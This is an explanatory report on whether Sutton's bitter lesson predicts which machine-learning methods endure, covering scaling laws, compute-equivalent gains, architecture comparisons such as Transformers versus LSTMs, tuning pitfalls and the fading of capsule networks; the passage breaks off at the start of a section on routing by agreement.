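# Scalability and the Bitter Lesson as Predictors of Which Machine Learning Methods Last

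## What does the bitter lesson claim, and what would it predict?

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research. It holds that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named the claim and gave its best-known defence in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and received the 2024 Turing Award for that work.

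Machine learning research moves in bursts, or *method booms*, in which someone introduces a method and many papers and variants follow. Some of these methods disappear within a few years, while others end up in nearly every leading system. Sutton wrote about rivalries that took decades to settle, and method booms are shorter and messier. Still, if he is right, his claim should help us guess during a boom whether the method will last.

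### The argument

Sutton's argument starts from the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend is a generalisation of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. Adding knowledge of the problem would then be one of the few ways left to improve performance, so they do that. Sutton argues that far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and that this benefits whichever methods can use it.

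Sutton grants that a researcher can both build in human knowledge and pursue methods that use more computation, but he expects the two to conflict in practice. Time spent on one approach can't be spent on the other, and people grow attached to the one they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to take advantage of more computation.

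The argument rests on four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture the special structure of the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. Deep learning later took the statistical approach further. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features (a hand-designed description of distinctive image patches), but modern neural networks use none of these.

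From this record Sutton draws four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales computation by search and learning.

Sutton singles out search and learning because both turn extra computation into better results without further human insight. With twice the computation, a chess program can examine more positions before it moves, and a learning program can play more practice games or fit a larger network to more data. A rule about where to put a rook helps about as much on a fast machine as on a slow one. Sutton also argues, more philosophically, that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the "meta-methods"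 that can find and capture that complexity.

Chess supports the bitter lesson less cleanly than Sutton suggests. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen notes, from the Deep Blue team's own description, that the machine evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second at its peak but scored each position with about 8,000 features. Many of these came from chess experts and from analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and the team thought this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue therefore combined large-scale search with human chess knowledge. A clearer win for the bitter lesson came two decades later with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had no hand-engineered features and started from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence,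 that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He also objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" sets no time limit, so the lesson is of little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next five years.

### A weak reading and a strong one

People who cite the essay often have different claims in mind. The crudest is the slogan "Scale Is All You Need". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, distinguishes this slogan from Sutton's argument, which compares methods with one another. Extra computation does little for a method that cannot use it, so researchers still have to find the methods that can.

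On the weak reading, the lesson is advice to prefer methods whose results keep improving as compute grows. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The weak reading allows built-in knowledge that does not interfere with improvement from more compute. Sutton's third observation commits him to the strong reading, that built-in knowledge eventually holds back progress.

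Theory supports the weak reading more than the strong one. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) presents a formal model in which a learner can have concepts as well as data. Concepts compensate for scarce data. As data accumulate, the value of concepts first rises, then falls past a threshold, and vanishes when data are abundant. The strong reading requires that knowledge become harmful, but in this model it only becomes worthless.

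Sutton has defended both readings. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed with Patel's suggestion that hand-tuning can work but scales much worse than compute. Earlier, Patel had asked why one could not begin with human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards. Sutton replied that there was never any reason why that had to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. On this account, at least part of the harm comes from researchers' habits. A laboratory may stop looking for alternatives, and a plot of a method's error against compute would not show this even if it showed a plateau.

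"General" in the bitter lesson describes the method, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero used the same training procedure for chess and Go, but each trained program played only one game. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and explicitly distinguishes general methods from general systems. As scaling proceeds, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Sutton criticises building human knowledge into systems, so specialisation alone does not contradict the lesson.

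### Convolution and the advice against symmetries

Sutton distrusts what is technically called *inductive bias*, an assumption built into a model or training procedure that favours some solutions before any data arrive. Every learning method needs some inductive bias, because many different rules fit any finite set of data. The argument can therefore only be about which assumptions to make and how strong they should be.

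Convolution shows how strong a successful one can be. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels in all. A layer that connects every pixel to every point of an output of the same size needs about 2.5 billion weights. A convolution with a three-by-three filter needs nine. The saving comes from assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. That second assumption is a symmetry. If *T* shifts an image and *f* is the convolution, then, apart from effects at the borders,

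*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*f*(*x*)),

so shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

Taken literally, Sutton's advice rules out one of his own examples of success. He credits modern vision to networks that use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but he later tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and says that such things should not be built in.

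Sutton's claim can be defended in two ways. Convolution may have been an intermediate step, with less built in than SIFT but more than its successor will have. In that case, a network without convolution should overtake it once there is enough compute and data. Or some assumptions may be safe at any scale because they exclude only wrong answers. A commenter on Brooks's *A Better Lesson* thought the trick was to constrain incorrect solutions without constraining correct ones, and added that it was not at all obvious how to do this. The two defenses lead to opposite forecasts for convolution at large scale, and Sutton's text is consistent with either.

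### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson* in reply to Sutton the following week. Brooks also begins with convolution. People designed it to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame, and making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. His broader objection is that human design has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People choose the architecture and the training regime, assemble enormous data sets, and put what they want the system to learn into the labels. They also design special chips that lock in a particular kind of network.

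Brooks's example is colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. A network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thinks no person would make this error, because people know that stop signs are red. Designers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or gather enough labelled images for the network to learn the correction. Brooks argues that the second option builds in knowledge just as much as the first, and that calling it anything else is "sleight of hand".

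A defender of Sutton can answer much of this. Sutton still leaves people the work of building methods that discover. People design an architecture, but once designed it can be reused on photographs, speech or text, and it improves with more compute. A hand-built colour stage helps with colour and stays about as good as its designer made it. The move from generalised cylinders to convolution also favours Sutton, since convolution encodes far less about objects.

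The point about data is harder to answer. People who label millions of images do put knowledge in, and the amount grows with the data set. Sutton himself came close to conceding this in 2025, when he described large language models as partly a way of putting in human knowledge. And if every human contribution that turns out to scale counts as a meta-method, no result could count against the lesson. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the results are in, which parts of a method are built-in knowledge.

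### Is computation still growing?

Brooks also attacked the premise, writing that Moore's law was slowing and that some computer architects reported the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. This has not happened for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and real workloads can differ a good deal.

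Other measures show faster growth. The yearly rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, and the last column compounds each rate over five years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | about 7× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | about 98× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 525× |
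| Compute used to train frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | about 3,100× |

Sales of computing power grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but the slowing is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Search, which uses its computation when a system runs, may have better prospects than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

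So the premise holds, though not quite for the reason Sutton gave, which was falling prices. Multiplying the yearly factors of 1.49 for cheaper chips and 3.5 for larger budgets gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Counted in doublings, only about a quarter of that growth came from cheaper computation, and the rest came from spending. This split is rough because the series cover different years. Falling prices alone would give a three-year research project about 3.3 times as much computation by its end, which is hardly the massive increase Sutton describes. Budgets cannot more than triple every year indefinitely. Brooks's complaint that the cost was moving out of reach of university departments has held up much better than his complaint about chips.

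### A prediction that could fail

Turning the essay into a forecast requires a definition of success. Here, *endurance* means that leading systems still use a method, whole or as a component, at least five years after its boom. A method can endure and still be replaced later. Hidden Markov models endured by this standard, since they were used in speech recognition for decades before deep learning displaced them.

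A method can survive whole, as those models did for a time. It can also survive as a component, as convolutional layers from computer vision do in the network that helps AlphaZero choose chess moves. Or only the idea may survive. AlphaZero looks ahead as Deep Blue did, but it uses a different search procedure and does not use the 8,000 features. This report does not count the survival of an idea as endurance, because ideas can be interpreted so loosely that almost any abandoned method has a descendant, and a forecast that counted such descendants could not be wrong.

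The weak reading implies that we can predict whether a new method will last by comparing it, during a boom, with its best simpler rival at several levels of compute. If its advantage holds or widens as compute grows, it should endure. If the advantage shrinks towards nothing, the method should drop out of leading systems once compute has grown enough to close the gap. Stating the horizon in compute as well as years partly answers Nielsen's objection to "ultimately". At recent rates, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about three-thousandfold in five years, enough for a real difference in scaling to become visible.

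Several outcomes would count against the prediction. A method might scale better than every rival and still fall out of use, or lose its advantage on every measured curve and still be used in leading systems after a thousandfold increase in compute. Because the claim is about tendencies, one such case would not refute it, but many would. The prediction would also fail if sorting methods by how they scale identified the ones that last no better than sorting them by early popularity. The sorting has to be done before the outcome is known, and Sutton's four cases don't meet that condition because he chose them knowing which methods had won. If compute stopped growing, the prediction would no longer apply, but it would not have been proved wrong. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about the past seventy years and need not hold for the next seventy.

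The strong reading makes a riskier prediction than the weak one. It predicts that the method with more built-in knowledge starts ahead, levels off, and falls behind, so the curves cross. If such a method instead keeps a constant lead across the whole range of compute, the strong reading is wrong about that method, though keeping it is still consistent with the weak reading.

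## How can you tell whether a method scales?

To compare two methods across a range of compute, researchers first train each one at several budgets, plot its error against the compute, and fit a curve to the points. For language models the error is usually the *loss*, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next.

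The fitted curve is usually a *scaling law* of this form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *F* · *C*^(−*γ*)

Here *C* is compute in FLOP. *L*∞ is the *irreducible loss*, which no amount of compute removes, because text is never perfectly predictable. It depends on the data, so two methods that train on the same data should share it. The rest, *F* · *C*^(−*γ*), is the reducible loss, and this is where methods differ. *F* is the *scaling coefficient* and *γ* the *scaling exponent*. Taking logarithms gives

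log(*L* − *L*∞) = log *F* − *γ* log *C*,

so the reducible loss is a straight line on log-log axes. The coefficient sets its height and the exponent sets its slope.

Exponents for language models are small, and small differences between them greatly change how much compute is needed. If *γ* is 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute. If *γ* is 0.07, it takes about 20,000 times as much.

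Each point on the curve should be the lowest loss the method can reach with a given amount of compute. If a model is badly tuned or the wrong size for its compute budget, its point lies above the true curve, and the fit then partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The difference between a loss of 2.9 and one of 3.0 is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into compute. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute *C*, and the new method reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*(*C*). Then *f*(*C*) is the *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more than the old method.

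Write *F*₁ and *γ*₁ for the old method, and *F*₂ and *γ*₂ for the new one. If the irreducible loss is the same for both, setting the reducible losses equal gives

*f*(*C*) = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^(1/*γ*₂) · *C*^(1 − *γ*₁/*γ*₂).

When the exponents are equal, *C* drops out, the two lines are parallel, and the gain is the same at every scale. When the new method has the larger exponent, its gain keeps growing with compute. When it has the smaller one, any early lead shrinks and eventually becomes a deficit. If one method levels off altogether, as the strong reading of the bitter lesson predicts for methods that rely on built-in knowledge, the gain is undefined at losses that method never reaches.

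In an invented example, the old method's reducible loss is 10·*C*^(−0.05) and the new method's is 20·*C*^(−0.07). The gain is then *C*^(2/7) / 2^(100/7), which equals 1 when *C* is 2^50.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Gain *f*(*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 0.26 |
| 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 26 |
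| 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 360 |

A laboratory that tried both methods at 10^13 FLOP would find that the new one needed almost four times as much compute, and would probably drop it. At 10^24 FLOP, the new method is 360 times as efficient as the other. A trial at one scale, however careful, can't reveal this.

The size of the gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. The new method can match a 10^20 FLOP run of the old one with a 26th of the compute, but the old method would need about 95 times the compute to match a 10^20 FLOP run of the new one.

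Real curves are rarely so far apart. *ArchSpace* (2026) gives the lowest measured losses for designs based on two open language models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP the losses are 3.2553 for Qwen3.5 and 3.2975 for OLMo3, and at 10^19 FLOP they are 3.0346 and 3.0837. Interpolating between the points gives Qwen3.5 a gain of about 1.24 at the lower budget and 1.31 at the higher. Its advantage may be growing, but a slightly unlucky run would also produce this difference.

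Scaling curves sometimes cross in practice. Developers of language models usually filter web text before training to remove spam and gibberish. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, with many passes over the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. But for their smallest model, with 15 million parameters (adjustable weights), they saw no sign that the unfiltered text would ever overtake four of the five filtered versions.

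This crossing depends on text being scarce. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, so a long training run repeated the same few documents many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same reversal in models trained on images with captions. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text may not outperform filtered text until about 10^30 FLOP, far beyond any training run to date. Human-designed filters may well do worse than no filtering eventually, as Sutton would expect, but they can still be the right choice for years.

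### Ten architectures compared

In an early broad comparison of architectures, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained over 100 models with ten architectures. The models ranged from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The reference point was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which each token can draw information directly from the others. They trained all the models on the same English web text, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on particular tasks) and tested their language understanding.

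The table gives the pretraining loss for the Transformer and five of its rivals. The size labels are only roughly comparable between architectures.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
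| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not given |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

Several other architectures matched the Transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, was slightly ahead at the tiny size and clearly behind at the largest, although its largest version used more compute per pass. Lightweight convolutions were almost level with the Transformer at the tiny size and far behind at the largest. A researcher who tested only tiny models would have had little reason to prefer the Transformer to either.

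Performer is an early form of linear attention, a family of substitutes for the Transformer's attention that need less compute and have since changed a good deal. It trailed the Transformer at every size, and the gap was still widening. From base to large, its log-perplexity (another name for the loss) fell by 2.7%, while the Transformer's fell by 8.4%. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes only the output layer, kept a small lead over the Transformer at every size, but its largest version needed about 75% more compute per pass, so part of that lead came from the extra compute.

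Tay and colleagues concluded that the plain Transformer scaled best, even though it was not the best at every size. They suggested that most leading language models may have stayed close to the plain design because new inductive biases are risky. This is largely what the bitter lesson would predict, with one exception.

The exception is the Switch Transformer, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its expert layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few, so the model can have many parameters without using them all on every token. Tay and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.23 for it, less than half the Transformer's 0.54. Anyone choosing methods by slope would have rejected it. But Tay and colleagues also warned that they had scaled the largest version badly, and its loss was higher than that of the next-smaller version.

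Later measurements found the opposite. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and measured the compute-equivalent gain of mixtures of experts over ordinary "dense" models, which they called "efficiency leverage". The gain grew with compute as a power law, and their formula predicted that a good design would have a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss using roughly a seventh of the compute.

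The second study is the better guide because Tian and colleagues first worked out how the best settings change with compute, then tested their forecast with a large run. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps regardless of size, so their results don't show the lowest loss attainable at each compute budget. Mixtures of experts have since become a leading design for large language models, contrary to what a measured slope had suggested.

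### From LSTMs to Transformers

The Transformer's rise is the most important case. Before it, language models were usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, with learned gates that control what they store and discard.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., November 2025, since revised) measures how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with compute. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper examines whether that gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

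The first experiments were *ablations*, which change one component and keep the rest the same. They measured how much compute each version of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Training with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
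| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains did not multiply. Multiplying the individual measurements for four of the changes gave a combined gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Swapping components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

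Next they trained whole families of models at increasing sizes. One family used a modern Transformer, another a "retro" Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and a third an LSTM. They took the irreducible loss to be 1.9 and fitted these curves to the reducible loss:

| Family | Fitted reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 · *C*^(−0.093) |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 · *C*^(−0.089) |
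| LSTM | 39.7 · *C*^(−0.067) |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so a decade of refinements shifted the line without changing its slope much. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. As in the invented example, the newer method has both the larger coefficient and the larger exponent, so the curves must cross somewhere. These fits cross at about 10^13 FLOP, but that is a thousandth of the smallest compute used in fitting them, so the exact crossing point is unreliable.

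The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77×. Its advantage over the previous standard grew with compute, so the Transformer also passes the test set out earlier for the weak reading of the bitter lesson.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 2023, assuming a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360×:

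- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers;
- 3.7× from a better division of the budget between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling;
- 2.6× from everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts.

The gains in this list multiply, so shares of the total make sense only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the top two changes account for 88% of the progress, and both matter more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress might come to only about 20×.

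A method can last without having a better scaling exponent. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding gave gains of 9% to 44%, and developers now treat all three as standard. They are easy to adopt, and their small advantage held as models grew. This is consistent with the weak reading, which requires an advantage to hold or widen.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Leading models in 2023 were thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses the first version of the paper, objects to its "heroic" extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to claims about 10^23. It adds that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales. The paper's revised version extrapolates only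 to about 10^22 FLOP, which is still far beyond the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is by holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical error in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, so the main risk is poor tuning of one of the families.

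The Transformer's exponent is fairly secure, since an independent study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data found values between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM's exponent is less certain because few people have studied how LSTMs scale, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues concede that an equally thorough search for ways to scale LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech. Transformers therefore seem to have the scaling advantage, but the figure of 352× could easily be several times too high or too low.

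Another error probably has the opposite effect, understating the already large share of the credit that belongs to methods that improve with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the paper treats mixtures of experts as a constant 2× gain, although Tian and colleagues found a larger gain that grows with compute.

A new method can seem to scale very well because it is compared with an outdated one, so it has to be compared with the best simpler method available. For example, successive Transformers with mixtures of experts seem to become about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, just because their budgets grow. They don't improve at all relative to dense Transformers, assuming the constant 2× advantage.

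### The problem of tuning

Training a model involves many *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training starts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how much these settings affect a scaling curve. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each scale, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

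Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. So the smallest experiments, which most researchers rely on to judge a new method, are the easiest to get wrong. This matters for the LSTM comparison, because Gundlach and colleagues used models of about this size, tried eight learning rates for each, and did not tune most other settings.

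Lourie and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which makes hundreds of trials practical. They used their approach to test where a Transformer's normalisation should go, a question that took the field years to settle, and correctly found that placing it before each block works better as models grow. But they advise against using an extrapolated curve to predict exact losses, because small errors compound.

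A dispute over optimizers shows how differences in tuning can affect comparisons between methods. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights based on its errors, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately, and their inventors have reported that they train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

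*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many claimed speedups over AdamW rested on a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup from matrix-based optimizers fell from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, the speedup would be too small to matter to developers of large models.

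Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered almost the same range of model sizes in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* and found a steady gain of about 1.4×, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had worked out how the learning rate and other settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gain quickly vanished. They suspect that incorrect scaling explains the conflicting results. But the studies also differ in the amount of training data, and the 1.1× figure comes from models trained on unusually large amounts.

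Scaling is hard to judge partly because small differences in loss translate into large differences in compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. An ordinary tuning mistake could therefore account for a gain of about 1.4×, but the Transformer's 29× gain over the LSTM is much harder to attribute to one.

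A fair ranking of methods also requires finished training runs. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this phase.

### Loss, accuracy, FLOP and time

So far "better" has meant a lower loss for the same FLOP. But users care about what a model can do, and the people who train it care about how long training takes and how much it costs. Methods can rank differently on these measures than on loss per FLOP.

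Loss averages over every token in a text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any given task, so a model with lower loss can still do worse on that task. In the Google comparison, a large MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler mixing step, had a slightly lower loss than a base-sized Transformer (1.73 against 1.75). After fine-tuning, the MLP-Mixer scored 52.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the Transformer scored 83.8. Tay and colleagues note that some of these tests require the model to compare two pieces of text in a part of the network where designs without attention do this poorly.

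Smaller changes can also separate loss from usefulness:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide Transformer of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256. The wide one had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised one model's pretraining loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208. The model with the higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning.
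- Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

Other evidence supports using loss to predict task performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and different ways of stretching limited data all fell on one curve from loss to task performance. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work that found the same across architectures, provided the pretraining data stayed fixed. The MLP-Mixer result is hard to reconcile with that, since all of Google's models used the same data. Fine-tuning may explain the discrepancy, because it tests both what a model has already learned and how well it adapts. Loss seems to be a good guide when the architecture stays much the same, but a less reliable one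 when a new method changes how information moves through the network.

The text used to measure the loss also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, checked how often ranking models by loss agreed with ranking them by benchmark score. When loss was measured on held-out training documents, the rankings agreed only 42% of the time. With selected web pages, benchmark text or code, they agreed 87% to 94% of the time. The figure for code is somewhat inflated because the developers chose the code partly for its agreement with programming benchmarks, but the gap is large.

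On hard tests, plotting accuracy instead of loss against compute shows no trend among small models, because they score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving the models varying amounts of help. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail the original test completely, which makes it possible to predict how larger models will do without help.

Sometimes accuracy is the only usable measure, because losses on different training data are hard to compare. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0× and better models a gain of 3.7×. Loss and accuracy gave conflicting results for one design, GPT-NeoX, which beat the older GPT-2 on loss but scored below it on the benchmarks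 at the largest budget. Patel and Han think noise may be the cause.

A method that needs fewer FLOP can still take longer to run, because hardware does some calculations much faster than others. In Google's tests, a large Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, needed about a fifth fewer FLOP per pass than a large ordinary Transformer, but completed 1.6 training steps per second compared with 3.6. Optimizers also differ in how long each step takes. Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, timed several and found that SOAP slowed down the most as models grew, which reduces any time it saves by needing fewer steps.

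Some of the most useful inventions barely change a plot of loss against FLOP. FlashAttention computes the same attention with fewer memory reads and writes, so it saves time without changing the FLOP count. Better normalisation can stop a large training run from collapsing, yet may show only a modest gain in a small model that would have trained stably anyway. Patel and Han argue that work on model design has been valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. A method like that can last because nobody could train the biggest models without it, even if it improves small models by a factor close to 1.

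## Why did capsule networks fade?

In 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published a working version of a new architecture, the capsule network. Hinton was already famous for helping to develop deep learning, and many researchers took up the idea. Nine years later, capsule networks are still used in small research niches but not in leading systems. The bitter lesson is an obvious explanation, because capsule networks have more knowledge about objects built in than convolutional networks do. Some researchers instead blame faults in the design, and others blame the chips and software of the time.

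### Parts, poses and votes

Convolutional networks are good at detecting which features an image contains, but worse at tracking how those features fit together. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey of the field (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte et al., 2022), illustrates this with the "Picasso problem", in which a network may still detect a face when the eyes, nose and mouth have changed places. Part of the cause is pooling, which summarises the responses in a small region and discards their exact positions.

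A *capsule* is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector that describes one object or part. The vector's length represents the probability that the object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as *pose*. OATML's *Are capsules a good idea?* (2020), a post from an Oxford research group, describes a pose as the transformation that would move an object from a reference position to its current one. For a flat image, this transformation takes six numbers to describe, which cover shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing.

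When the viewpoint changes, the poses of a nose and the face both change, but the relation between them stays the same. A fixed matrix can therefore turn the nose's pose into a prediction of the face's pose, called a *vote*. If the votes from the nose, mouth and eyes agree, there is probably a face. The votes disagree when those features are rearranged, as in a Picasso face.

Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsules in 2011, but their system needed someone to supply the transformation matrices. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) had the network learn them. They also argued that convolution handles shifts, but that for other changes of viewpoint a convolutional network needs either a grid of detectors that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions or exponentially more labelled images. With ten steps along each of the six dimensions of an object's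 pose, the grid would have a million points, while a capsule can record the pose in six numbers.

### Routing by agreement

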